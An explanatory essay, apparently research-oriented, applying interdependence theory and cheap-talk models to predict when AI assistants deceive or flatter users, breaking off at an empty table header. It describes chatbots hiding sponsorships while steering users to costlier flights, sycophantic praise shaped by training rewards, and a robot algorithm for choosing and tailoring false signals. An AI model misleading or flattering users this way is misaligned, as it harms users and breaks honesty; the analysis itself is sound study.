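# Can conflict of interest between user and assistant predict AI deception and sycophancy?

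## How interdependence theory describes a social situation

Interdependence theory is a branch of social psychology that describes a social situation by how each person's actions affect their own outcomes and other people's. The American psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set it out in 1959, and researchers have since applied it to couples, negotiators and colleagues. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in conversations that also have two sides, choices for each, and something to gain or lose. In some of these conversations, the assistant misleads or flatters the user. It is an open question whether the theory's description of a situation can help predict when this will happen.

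In a simple test case, a traveller asks a booking site's assistant for a flight on a fixed day, and two flights fit. One costs $300. The other costs $500 and is no better, but its airline pays the site a 10 percent commission on each ticket, and the site has given the assistant standing instructions to favour that airline. The traveller doesn't know about the commission. The booking site is the operator, meaning the business that deploys the model and writes its standing instructions. The provider is the company that trained the model. The prices are invented, but the set-up follows one that Wu, Liu and colleagues used in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) to test commercial models.

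A commission that influences the recommendation itself is a harder case than most advertising in general-purpose chatbots. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes a cautious pattern in those chatbots, with clearly labelled sponsored units, and no advertising at all in Claude. Interdependence theory can describe the conflict of interest that such a commission creates.

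### The outcome matrix

The theory's basic tool is the outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses for every combination of their actions. Suppose the assistant can recommend either flight, and the traveller can either book at once or check other sites first. Checking takes effort that the traveller values at $20, and it always ends with the traveller booking the cheap flight, which earns the operator no commission. Each cell below shows the traveller's result and then the operator's, in dollars, relative to booking the cheap flight at once.

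| | Traveller books at once | Traveller checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends the $300 flight | 0, 0 | −20, 0 |
| Assistant recommends the $500 flight | −200, +50 | −20, 0 |

Counting the operator's money as the assistant's outcome is a modelling choice. The model has no money of its own, and what, if anything, it might have at stake is a separate question.

Kelley and Thibaut traced each party's results to three sources: the party's own choice, the other party's choice, and the way the two choices combine. Borden's (1983) master's thesis, *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, shows the arithmetic, which needs only averages of rows, columns and diagonals. For the traveller, booking at once averages −100 and checking averages −20, so the traveller's own choice makes a difference of 80. The assistant's choice makes a difference of 100, because the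 traveller averages −10 after the cheap recommendation and −110 after the expensive one. The diagonal averages also differ by 100, because checking helps only when the recommendation was expensive.

A party's dependence is how much the other party's actions determine its outcomes. Kelley and Thibaut's measure squares the three differences and divides the sum of the squares that involve the other party by the total. For the traveller, this is (100² + 100²) / (80² + 100² + 100²), or about 0.76. For the operator, this is about 0.67, because the operator earns the commission only if the traveller books without checking. A party's power is how much it can determine the other's outcomes without being affected in return. The measure of power subtracts one party's dependence from the other's. The gap is only 0.09, although the traveller has $200 at risk and the operator $50. The measure uses shares,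 not amounts, so a small gap does not by itself show that two parties are evenly placed.

The theory reached this form in stages. According to the handbook chapter *Interdependence theory* (2012), Thibaut and Kelley's *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) dealt with dependence and power, rules and norms, and coordination and cooperation. Their *Interpersonal Relations* (1978) systematically analyzed two-by-two matrices and derived four dimensions from them. *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003), by Kelley and several colleagues, added two dimensions and analyzed 21 types of situation.

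### Measuring how far interests agree

Correspondence of outcomes is how far two parties' outcomes rise and fall together. Kelley and Thibaut gave it an index that runs from +1 (full agreement) to −1 (full conflict):

index of correspondence = 2 × covariance of the two parties' outcomes / (variance of one + variance of the other)

Borden writes the formula in another form, as twice the sum of the paired products of the three differences described above, divided by the sum of all six squares. The two forms are equivalent because, in a table of four equally weighted cells, the covariance is a quarter of the summed products and the two variances add up to a quarter of the summed squares, so the quarters cancel.

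The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in this literature, illustrates the calculation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The four cells are, in order, both cooperate (8 each), only the first player defects (12 for the first, 0 for the second), only the second defects (0 for the first, 12 for the second), and both defect (4 each). Each player's average over the four cells is 6. The first player's distances from that average are +2, +6, −6 and −2, and the second player's are +2, −6, +6 and −2. Multiplying the two players' distances in each cell gives 4, −36, −36 and 4, which sum to −64. Each player's squared distances sum to 80, so the index is 2 × (−64) / (80 + 80) = −0.8.

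The players' interests conflict strongly in that situation, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Parties can therefore still gain from each other when the index is negative.

The index for the flight table is about −0.5, while an ordinary correlation between the two parties' outcomes would be −0.99, near-perfect conflict. They differ because the stakes are unequal. When one party's outcomes vary much more than the other's, the denominator grows and moves the index closer to zero. If one party has nothing at stake, its outcomes have no variance and the index is exactly zero, however badly the other party fares. The index also requires both parties' outcomes to be on one scale, which looks easy when both are in dollars but is much harder when one is a person's satisfaction and the other is whatever a company or a trained model stands to gain.

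### Six dimensions in theory, five in people's heads

The full theory has six dimensions. The labels below are the modern ones.

| Dimension | What varies | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | How far each party's outcomes rest on what both of them do | High: the price paid and the commission both turn on the recommendation and on whether the traveller checks |
| Power | How far one party settles the other's outcomes without being affected in return | The assistant chooses what to recommend, but the traveller can look elsewhere |
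| Conflict | How far the best result for one is the worst for the other | High: the operator's best cell is the traveller's worst |
| Coordination | How far a party does better by fitting its action to the other's | Checking pays only after the expensive recommendation |
| Future interdependence | How far present behaviour affects later dealings between the same parties | Low for a one-off visitor, higher for a regular customer |
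| Information certainty | How far each party knows what the other wants and how their actions affect each other | Low for the traveller, who has not heard of the commission |

Conflict is correspondence with the sign reversed. Information certainty concerns how well each party knows what the other wants and how each affects the other, which is only part of what matters with an assistant. Information asymmetry is broader, and exists whenever one party knows something relevant that the other does not know and cannot easily check. A hidden commission falls under both. A nine-hour layover that the assistant can see and the traveller cannot is an asymmetry even if each knows what the other wants.

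Kelley and Thibaut derived their dimensions from the mathematics of matrices, which leaves open whether people think in these terms. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Do People Think About Interdependence?*. They wrote 242 statements about situations and cut them to 72 with the help of ten scholars who knew the theory. In four online studies of about 300 Americans each, participants described a recent event from their own lives in roughly ten sentences, then rated how well statements of this kind fitted it. In two of the studies, the researchers picked a random time on the previous day and asked about an interaction near it, so that participants would not just choose the most memorable one.

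The final questionnaire, the Situational Interdependence Scale, has 30 items and covers five dimensions. Coordination was dropped because ratings of statements meant to mark opposite ends of its scale rose together instead of moving in opposite directions, and even the experts had trouble sorting the statements. The power dimension was kept only after the team replaced abstract statements about control over outcomes with plain questions about who had the most control or the least influence.

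Another study in the same paper tested whether outsiders perceive a situation the way participants do. Each of 514 people described a situation that was low or high on one assigned dimension, and six trained raters then judged it from the written description alone. Among people assigned a given dimension, their own ratings and the raters' correlated at between .66 and .81. Across all 514 descriptions, the correlations were lower, ranging from .61 for conflict to .29 for future interdependence. Someone reading a transcript of a user's chat with an assistant is in much the same position as those raters, and on this evidence can expect to judge conflict fairly well and future interdependence rather poorly.

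People do not fully separate the five dimensions. On a standard measure of how well the five-part model matched the answers, where 1 is a perfect match, the final questionnaire scored between .74 and .85, which Gerpott and colleagues defend as normal for research on how people interpret situations. The dimensions also overlap in daily life. In one study, ratings of conflict and information certainty correlated at −.65, so people who thought their interests clashed also tended to think that neither side understood what the other wanted. The correlation shrank to −.28 when participants played a fixed laboratory game. It will therefore be hard to tell from natural conversations which of the two is affecting behavior, and experiments that vary one at a time are more informative.

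Conflict was also the dimension most closely tied to behaviour. In the final study, 280 people played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much to share. Their ratings on the five dimensions accounted for 32 percent of the variation in how much they gave, and conflict was the only dimension with a statistically significant effect of its own. However, participants rated the situation after choosing, so some who kept the money may have called it a conflict to excuse themselves.

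The link to deception is weaker. Among 192 people describing everyday events, perceived conflict had a modest correlation (.28) with the impression that someone was being deceptive. Both ratings also came from the same person recalling the same event.

No published study appears to have rated conversations between users and assistants on this scale. For now, any match between the dimensions and findings about language models is an after-the-fact interpretation by people who know both literatures.

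### The given and the effective matrix

Even a perfect description of a situation is not enough to predict what happens in it. Machia writes in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships* that "conflict itself does not cause any exact outcomes"; predictions also depend on who is in conflict and under what constraints. Kelley and Thibaut therefore used two matrices. The given matrix holds the outcomes that the situation offers, considering only each party's own interests. Behaviour follows the effective matrix, which holds the same outcomes reweighted by a party's values, habits or, in the case of a model, training.

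Borden illustrates the step with a couple and a dirty apartment. In the given matrix, the man dislikes cleaning and would be happiest if his partner did it alone, while she would like them both to clean. The index of correspondence is +.16. He then considers that cleaning will please her and that he likes doing things with her, and she makes a similar adjustment. In the effective matrix the index rises to +.61, and they will probably clean together. Caring about the partner is one way to reweight outcomes. Kelley and Thibaut also allowed for people who want to maximize the joint total, get equal results, or beat the other person by as much as possible.

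In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the weights can change what the players choose. If each player adds half of the other's outcome to their own, mutual cooperation is worth 12 to each and mutual defection 6. A lone defector still gets 12, and a lone cooperator gets 6. The index rises from −0.8 to zero, and neither player has any reason to prefer one choice over the other. If each player counts the other's outcome in full, the index is +1 and both cooperate.

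The same calculation applies to the flight. If the traveller books at once, the expensive recommendation earns the operator $50 and costs the traveller $200. An assistant should recommend the cheap flight if it values a dollar to the traveller at more than 25 cents to the operator, and the expensive one if it values it at less. Two models with identical instructions can therefore face the same given matrix but act on different effective matrices. The weights describe which trades a model makes, whether or not it cares about anybody.

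Nobody can observe an effective matrix directly, and Borden asked whether the distinction describes a real process or is only a conceptual aid. If a researcher infers a model's weights from its recommendations and then uses those weights to explain the same recommendations, the theory has predicted nothing. The weights are useful only if those estimated from one set of situations also predict the model's recommendations in another.

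### Deception, sycophancy, lying and error

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, by statement, omission or framing, in pursuit of some end other than truth. Lying is the narrower act of asserting something you believe is false so that the listener will believe it. An assistant that recommends the $500 flight as "a great choice for your dates" and leaves out both the cheaper flight and the commission has not lied, but it has left the traveller with the false belief that it chose impartially from the available flights.

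The distinction matters in practice because models that promote a sponsor seem to do it largely without false statements, so a test that looked only for lies would miss most of it. Wu and colleagues detected no false flight details in their assistants' unrequested pitches for sponsored flights, though the assistants often concealed the sponsorship. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for others, by 96 percentage points, while the gap for fabrication was 3 points.

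Plain error is a false statement that serves no such end, as when an assistant misreads the timetable and gives the wrong departure time. One wrong answer rarely shows which kind it is, but a pattern can. Careless errors should affect all airlines equally, so if the mistakes favour whichever airline is paying and disappear when the payment stops, carelessness is a poor explanation. To call a model's statement a lie, a researcher also needs some evidence of what the model "takes to be false". The usual proxies are that the correct fact was in the model's input, or that the model gives the right answer when it has no incentive to give a wrong one.

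Sycophancy means giving a user agreement or praise that the facts do not support. Researchers disagree about exactly what it includes, but a sycophantic reply clearly may or may not also fit each of the other three terms. Suppose the traveller has bought two separate tickets with 35 minutes between the flights at a large airport, and asks the assistant, "Wasn't that clever?" The assistant answers that the plan is wonderfully efficient and gets the traveller home two hours earlier than the usual connection. The timetable does show that saving, and "wonderfully efficient" is an opinion, so nothing in the reply is a lie. The reply is still sycophantic, because it praises the plan and ignores that the traveller will quite likely miss the second flight. If the assistant left out that risk in order to please the traveller, the reply is also deceptive.

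Now suppose the assistant correctly says that check-in closes 60 minutes before departure, the traveller insists that it closes 20 minutes before, and the assistant agrees. The assistant is being sycophantic by making a false statement. The statement is a lie if the model still has the right figure and would give it to someone who had not pushed, but an error if the traveller's confidence has actually changed the model's answer.

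## What theory predicts about when an assistant will deceive

Wagner and Arkin, two roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used Thibaut and Kelley's theory to derive an unusually explicit rule for when to deceive, though the theory was not developed to explain deception. *Acting Deceptively*, their 2011 paper extending work from 2009, describes a robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot can hide in one of three corridors and leave muddy tracks leading to another. Wagner and Arkin wrote an algorithm to determine whether such a trick is worth attempting.

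### A deception rule for robots

The algorithm starts from two models, one of the robot and one of its partner, which list the actions open to each and what each would gain or lose. It combines them into an outcome matrix and computes where the matrix lies on the theory's dimensions. The rule uses two of these, dependence (from 0 to 1) and correspondence of outcomes (from −1 to +1). If dependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33, the algorithm returns "true", meaning the situation warrants deception. Here "warrants" means only that misleading the partner could benefit the robot, whether or not it is morally justified.

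Wagner and Arkin call the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. A robot whose results don't depend on what its partner does gains nothing by changing the partner's mind, and if the two parties' results rise and fall together, the truth serves the robot as well as a falsehood would. Even when both conditions hold, the robot still needs a false signal that the partner will notice and act on.

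They tested the rule on five standard games. In the table, "cooperate" and "defect" stand for each game's two actions. Each pair of numbers gives the two players' outcomes, with the defector's first when only one defects.

| Situation | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Dependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
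| Competitive | 6, 6 | 12, 0 | 6, 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12, 12 | 8, 0 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8, 8 | 12, 0 | 4, 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8, 8 | 12, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

Most of this fits ordinary experience, since poker players bluff and teammates rarely mislead each other. Trust and Chicken fit less well. In Trust, it is best to match the other player, cooperating if they cooperate and defecting if they defect. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, it is best to do the opposite of what the other does. A driver who can convince the other that he will never swerve has an obvious use for a false signal. But the two games have identical coordinates, because the measures square or multiply the effects of the players' choices, which removes the difference between gaining by matching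 and gaining by mismatching. The algorithm therefore has to treat the games alike, and it rejects both because 0.2 is well above −0.33.

Wagner and Arkin give Chicken a "Yes/No" because they expect deception to become worthwhile when the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. This is plausible, but if only the lone defector's payoff grows, it has to rise from 12 to about 135 before correspondence falls below their cut-off of −0.33.

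The results are just as sensitive to the other threshold. The competitive game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, has a dependence of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.51 would have excluded the clearest conflict in the table. Wagner and Arkin describe both thresholds as constants to be set for each application, and the theory does not specify their values.

They also ran a simulation with 1,000 matrices of random numbers. In the control condition, two simulated players chose the actions with the best results for themselves. In another, one player showed the other a falsified matrix whenever the rule returned "true". The rule returned "true" for only 19.1 percent of the matrices, but deceiving in those 191 cases significantly raised the deceiver's average result, even when the deception worked only 80 percent of the time. Because the matrices were random and not drawn from conversations,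 the 19.1 percent figure doesn't indicate how often an assistant has a reason to mislead someone.

A deeper problem with treating any of this as evidence is that the definition of deception already contains most of the rule. Wagner and Arkin take their definition from biology: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". They infer conflict from the falsehood, because a speaker whose interests matched the listener's could have told the truth. They infer dependence from the benefit. Under this definition, a lie that comforts the listener but brings the liar nothing does not count as deception. If deception instead means causing a false belief for some end other than truth, the speaker doesn't have to benefit and the rule no longer follows. Wagner and Arkin call for psychological experiments to test whether people deceive in the situations that the algorithm selects.

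The same paper covers how to deceive, which depends more on the listener. The robot identifies which of its partner's actions would hurt it most, works out a false matrix in which that action looks worse and the alternatives look better, and picks from its stock the false signal most likely to create that impression. To do this, it must know what the partner can perceive. In simulated games of hide-and-seek, a seeker that had no sensors and could only guess missed the hider about 66 percent of the time. The hider succeeded 78 percent of the time when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors, and 95 percent of the time when it knew exactly which sensors the seeker had. An assistant is in a good position to deceive in this way, because a user's messages often reveal what the user knows and has overlooked.

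### Advice to a listener who knows about the bias

The seekers in these experiments believe the false signals, whereas economists usually assume a warier listener. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a model in which a well-informed adviser with a known bias sends a message to someone who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this kind of model "cheap talk", because sending the message doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff and the listener can't verify it.

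Suppose a user asks a cloud company's assistant how much storage to buy. The assistant knows the right amount, but the user knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 gigabytes. The user wants to buy exactly the right amount, and the company always wants the user to buy 50 gigabytes more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and its ideal amount. The 50-gigabyte gap is a bias of 1/20 on the model's scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

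Exact figures are useless here. If the user believed them, the assistant would add 50 gigabytes. A user who expected this would subtract 50, which would give the assistant a reason to add 100, and so on. Rough categories can work because the assistant can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may be further than even the company wants.

With a bias of 1/20, the assistant can credibly send three messages, "small", "medium" and "large". The cut points between them are at 2/15 and 7/15 of the range, or about 133 and 467 gigabytes. The user buys the middle of the reported category, which is 67 gigabytes for "small", 300 for "medium" and 733 for "large". If the true need is 133 gigabytes, the company would like to sell 183, which is equally far from 67 and 300. The company therefore prefers "small" just below this cut point and "medium" just above it, so the assistant has no reason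 to misreport the category.

For the cut points to balance in this way, each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 200 gigabytes. At most three categories fit, with widths of about 133, 333 and 533 gigabytes. With four, even if the lowest had almost no width, the other three would need at least 200, 400 and 600 gigabytes, which is more than the whole range. With a bias of 1/4, or 250 gigabytes, a second category would have to be 1,000 gigabytes wider than the first. That leaves no room for the first, so no message is informative and the user buys 500 gigabytes whatever the assistant says.

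Crawford and Sobel proved that stable communication always takes this form. Communication is stable when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) apply the model to a user who slants the data they give to a machine-learning system, and derive the same limit of 1/4. Here the user informs the system rather than the reverse, but the limit depends only on the gap between the two sides' ideals. They also show that the limit applies to questions with a single dimension. When the uncertainty has several dimensions and is symmetrical in every direction, some information gets through however large the bias is, because the two sides don't disagree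 about the dimensions at right angles to it. For example, an assistant with a strong bias towards expensive flights could still give reliable advice on which of two equally expensive flights has more legroom.

A commission on one airline creates a greater conflict than a preference for slightly larger purchases, because the operator wants the traveller to book that airline whatever the traveller needs. Wolitzky notes in *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course, that no message is informative when the adviser always wants the same decision, or when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A traveller who understood the commission would therefore ignore the recommendation.

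The storage user knows less than the assistant but isn't fooled. A user who hears "small" correctly concludes that the right amount is below 133 gigabytes, and buys too much about as often as too little. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, shows that an adviser could produce every outcome of the 1982 model with only true but vague statements, and that nobody can deceive a listener who ignores the messages.

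This protection works on average but can fail in a single case. In an example from Sobel, the adviser always says "B" in one of two possible states of the world and sometimes says it in the other. A rational listener knows how often "B" is misleading, but when it does mislead, the adviser could have moved the listener closer to the truth and did not, which is deception by Sobel's definition. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, raises a similar puzzle about a predator that copies its prey's mating flash. Once the prey have learned that a flash is as likely to come from a predator as from a mate, it no longer sways them, and it is unclear whether the flash is still deceptive.

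Speakers can repeatedly deceive listeners in the same direction only if the listeners trust them too much. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, acknowledges that the equilibrium theory he helped to create does not explain such deception. He cites a US regulatory case about a stock analyst whose employer wanted an internet company's banking business. The analyst publicly kept a favourable rating on the company while its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and disparaged it in private emails. Investors had good reason to discount a rating from someone with those motives, so Crawford asks why anybody believed it.

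Trusting a biased assistant can serve the user better than being wary of it. If the storage user believes every figure and the assistant adds 50 gigabytes each time, the user always buys 50 gigabytes too much. The wary user, who has only three categories to go on, is typically wrong by about 126 gigabytes. Trusting also remains better than ignoring the advice until the bias reaches roughly 300 gigabytes. An experiment that only counts misleading replies therefore doesn't measure how much harm they do.

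Two assumptions in Crawford and Sobel's model fit AI assistants poorly. The first is that the listener knows the adviser's bias, but users usually cannot see the operator's instructions. The second is that the adviser adjusts its exaggeration to the listener's scepticism. A language model may instead have learned in training to exaggerate by a fixed amount, which users could subtract if they knew it. In practice, users know so little about the instructions or the exaggeration that it is probably better to start by assuming they trust the assistant's advice.

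### Whose outcomes count

Both theories require values for the assistant's payoffs in the matrix. These could come from the operator, the provider or the training process, and the choice of source can change the prediction.

When the conflict is over sales, it is natural to treat the operator as the party whose interests conflict with the user's. But the operator's financial interest can affect a reply only if it reaches the model through something such as standing instructions, the wording of a product database or further training. Two operators may earn the same commission from an airline, but if only one tells the model to favour that airline, the commission can't explain why their replies differ.

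The provider's interests may be closer to the user's than the operator's are. A company that sells access to its model through thousands of operators gets no share of a booking site's commission, and it may lose customers if the public learns that its model cheats travellers. But a provider that runs its own chat service may gain from replies that keep people subscribed, whether or not they are accurate.

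The training reward is a score that training assigns to the model's replies and uses to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If human raters preferred praise, training will have made praise more likely. The model usually receives no score when it talks to a customer, but past rewards help explain the weights in its effective matrix.

Researchers should choose whose interest to count before they look at the replies. There are several candidates, so someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a party that benefited. When an assistant is instructed to sell, the obvious choice is the operator's interest in revenue. When it flatters users without being asked, user approval is a better choice, because it is a proxy for what training probably rewarded.

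A single party can have reasons both to mislead a user and to be honest. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) describes a shopping site that earns a commission when an expensive pair of headphones tops the results but suffers a loss when the user is dissatisfied. The site follows a price-conscious user's request only if the commission is smaller than the loss. The example treats dissatisfaction as automatic, but a traveller who never learns of a cheaper flight won't be dissatisfied about missing it. If the operator earns a $50 commission by hiding that flight and loses $200 of future business when the traveller finds out, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 25 percent.

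### The flight, on a common scale

The next two matrices use invented numbers, with one scale of satisfaction for both parties. The first covers the same choices as the earlier flight table, which was in dollars. Each cell gives the user's outcome, then the outcome for the company, which is the operator.

| | User accepts | User checks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends the cheap flight | 8, 2 | 7, 2 |
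| Assistant recommends the sponsored flight | 4, 6 | 7, 2 |

Correspondence is 2 × (−10) / (9 + 12), or about −0.95, and the company's dependence is again about 0.67. Wagner and Arkin's rule returns "true".

The rule gives the same answer for the dollar version of this case, where the commission was $50 and correspondence was about −0.5. But if the commission in that version falls below about $32, correspondence rises above −0.33 and the rule returns "false", even though the operator would still earn more from a misled traveller than from a well-advised one. Correspondence moves towards zero only because the stakes become more unequal. The incentive to deceive is weaker but remains, and a weak incentive may be enough when deceiving takes little effort.

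Cheap-talk reasoning also includes the user's choice between accepting a recommendation and checking it. Checking always gives the user 7. Accepting gives 8 if the recommendation is honest and 4 if it is sponsored, so it is worthwhile only if the user thinks the recommendation is at least 75 percent likely to be honest. But if users accept, the company does best by always recommending the sponsored flight. Users who understand this will check, so they will get 7 and the company will get 2. The company earns its 6 only from users who don't know about the commission or who underestimate its influence. A suspicious user who checks an honest recommendation gets 7 instead of 8, and the company gains nothing from the suspicion.

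### Feedback on a weak plan

In the second matrix, a user shows the assistant a weak business plan. The assistant can praise the plan or point out its faults, and the user can then act on the plan as it stands or revise it. The assistant's outcome is the user's approval, such as a good rating. The user has two outcomes, which are how they feel during the conversation and how the business does later.

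| What the assistant and user do | Approval | User's immediate outcome | User's later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, act | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Praise, revise | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Candour, act | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Candour, revise | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Approval and the user's immediate outcome are identical in every row, so their correspondence is +1.0. The correspondence between approval and the later outcome is 2 × (−24) / (36 + 32), or about −0.71. The conversation, the replies and the user are the same in both calculations, so whether the assistant's and user's interests appear to agree perfectly or conflict strongly depends on whether the outcome is measured at the end of the chat or after the business opens.

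Whether praise is worse for the user depends on how much later success counts relative to immediate pleasure. If a point of each counts the same, praise is better for the user, by 8 to 6 for one who acts and 12 to 10 for one who revises. Candour is better once later points count for more than 1.5 times as much, and at exactly 1.5 the correspondence between approval and the user's combined outcome is zero. Someone about to invest their savings should probably weight the later outcome far more heavily than that, but a person who wants encouragement for a hobby might not.

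Wagner and Arkin's rule misses this case even with the later outcomes. Approval in the matrix depends only on whether the assistant praises the plan, not on whether the user then acts or revises, so the assistant's dependence is zero and the rule returns "false". But approval is also something the user does. If the columns showed the user approving or withholding approval, approval would depend entirely on the user and the assistant's dependence would be 1. The result depends on which of the user's actions the researcher puts in the columns, so it is best to choose the action that the training reward or the operator's revenue responds to.

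A later experiment by Wagner, one of the same roboticists, shows how shared interests can lead a robot to deceive. In *Lies and Deception*, a humanoid robot looked at a playing card while a person guessed its colour, then announced whether the guess was right without having to show the card. In the cooperative version, both players gained 10 points if the person believed the guess was right and lost 10 otherwise. Over 20 rounds, the robot told everyone who guessed wrongly that they were right, and it never misled anyone who guessed correctly. In a competitive version, where the robot gained when the person felt wrong, a robot with a selfish setting told everyone who guessed correctly that they had failed.

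The robot had no concept of lying and chose whichever announcement scored more points, so the experiment illustrates the logic of the matrices but is not evidence about language models. The experiment's most useful condition combined the competitive game with an altruistic setting, which made the robot choose by the person's points instead of its own. This robot also told people with wrong guesses that they were right. Concern for the user does not prevent flattery if the assistant values how the user feels at that moment.

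### Six predictions

Each prediction below is about one dimension and assumes that the other dimensions and the model stay the same. Neither theory was written with language models in mind, so these predictions are extensions of the theories, not part of the original results.

1. **Conflict.** The more the operator gains at the user's expense, the more often the assistant will mislead the user in the operator's favour. Flattery will follow a different pattern. It will be most common where approval agrees with what the user wants now and conflicts with what the user will need later. If commercial deception is equally common at every level of conflict, the central claim fails.

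2. **Dependence.** Deception will be more common when the payoff hinges on something the user does. An operator that earns a commission on each booking can profit from a false belief, while one that receives a flat fee for displaying the airline cannot. A model that steers users just as hard under both arrangements is probably following its instructions without regard to the payoff behind them.

3. **Power.** An assistant will exploit users more when they have no other source of advice and no way to penalise it. It will flatter them more when they control something that it has been trained or told to secure, such as a high rating. Giving users more power should therefore reduce self-serving advice and may increase sycophancy.

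4. **Information asymmetry.** Deception will be more common on matters that the user cannot check, and its form will change with what can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A departure time is easy to verify, so an assistant with a motive to mislead should state it correctly and leave out the nine-hour layover. Silence works best when the user does not know whether the assistant has the missing fact, a condition under which Sobel finds that partial disclosure can persist. Wu and colleagues' assistants, which hid sponsorships but gave correct flight details, fit this pattern, although that finding came first and so cannot count as a test.

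5. **Future interdependence.** The prospect of meeting again will reduce lies that the user is likely to discover and increase flattery that the user enjoys. A regular customer who finds a cheaper flight may take years of bookings elsewhere, while a writer who hears every week that their novel is brilliant has a reason to return. A study that lumps the two behaviours together could find no effect at all. The future also has to reach the model somehow, through its instructions, its memory of the user or later training, because a lost customer does not by itself change what the model writes.

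6. **Coordination.** Assistants will be more truthful when the company gains only if the user's action fits the facts, as when a delivery service needs the customer to be at home at the right time. They will be less truthful when the company gains from a mismatch, as when a gym profits from members who overestimate how often they will go. This is the least secure of the six. The standard measures give Trust and Chicken the same coordinates, and Gerpott and colleagues had to drop coordination from their questionnaire, so a researcher would first need a reliable way to tell such situations apart.

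## Studies of people: do these dimensions predict lying and distrust?

Thibaut and Kelley devised their dimensions to describe people, so studies of people are the natural first test. Economists have run many experiments in which people can lie for money. Most vary only the payoffs, so they test the prediction about conflict much better than the predictions about power or future dealings.

### Lying for money

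The best-known design comes from Gneezy's *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). Two strangers play once. The sender sees two ways of splitting some money, A and B, and must tell the receiver that one of them will earn the receiver more. The receiver, who sees neither split, then chooses which one takes effect. A is always better for the receiver and B for the sender, so recommending B is a selfish lie.

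Gneezy ran three versions of the experiment with 75 senders in each. Thirty-six percent of senders lied when a successful lie gained them $1 and cost the receiver $1. Only 17 percent lied when the same gain cost the receiver $10, and 52 percent lied when the gain and the loss were both $10. Senders evidently cared about both their own gain and the harm to the receiver.

Both effects reappeared in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, where 30 senders faced many different payoffs. They sent the false message 61 percent of the time when interests conflicted, and about 25 percent of the time when interests were aligned or the sender had nothing at stake. They lied more when they could gain €5 or €10 (56 percent) than when they could gain €1 or nothing (34 percent). They lied less when the receiver could lose €10 or more (37 percent) than when the possible loss was €5 or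 less (47 percent). The 25 percent under aligned interests is odd because a false message would presumably have hurt both players if the receiver believed it. Some senders may have made mistakes, or expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they were told. Researchers studying assistants would similarly need to measure how often false statements occur without a conflict of interest before attributing them to one.

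The index of correspondence explains only part of this pattern. It is −1 in both of Gneezy's versions with equal stakes, so it cannot explain why lying rose from 36 to 52 percent when the stakes grew tenfold. It is about −0.2 in the version where the receiver had ten times as much at stake as the sender, and lying was rarest there. But the index would also be about −0.2 if the sender stood to gain $10 and the receiver to lose $1, and lying would probably be common then. Predicting how often people lie therefore requires knowing each side's stakes separately.

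The payoffs may also affect people's preferences more than their willingness to lie. In a control condition of Gneezy's experiment, participants chose between the two options without sending a message. In the three versions, 66, 42 and 90 percent chose the selfish option. These rates were well above the rates of lying, so some people wanted the money but would not lie for it. Hurkens and Kartik (2009) showed in *Would I Lie to You?* that Gneezy's results are consistent with just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. Kelley and Thibaut's effective matrix can represent the first kind by subtracting a large amount from any payoff obtained by lying, but we cannot tell from the given matrix who these people are.

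People also differ in how much they lie when there is no other player to harm. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. They couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they knew how often each number should come up. From this, they estimated that 39 percent of people were fully honest and about 20 percent lied as much as possible. Many of the rest lied but reported a number below the most profitable one, perhaps to avoid looking dishonest.

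### Lies that help the listener

Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, changed the game so that a lie could benefit the receiver. The sender learns that a die has come up 2 and tells the receiver a number from 1 to 6, truthfully or not. The receiver then picks a number. In one version, each player gets $20 if the receiver picks 2 and $30 otherwise, but only the sender knows these payoffs. A lie that the receiver believes therefore earns each of them an extra $10.

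Economists call this a Pareto white lie because it benefits both sides. An altruistic white lie helps the receiver at the sender's expense, and a selfish black lie helps the sender at the receiver's expense. The table adds these to Gneezy's three versions, which are all selfish lies. The correspondence figures come from applying the index from interdependence theory to each experiment's payoffs.

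| Experiment | Liar's gain | Listener's gain | Correspondence | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
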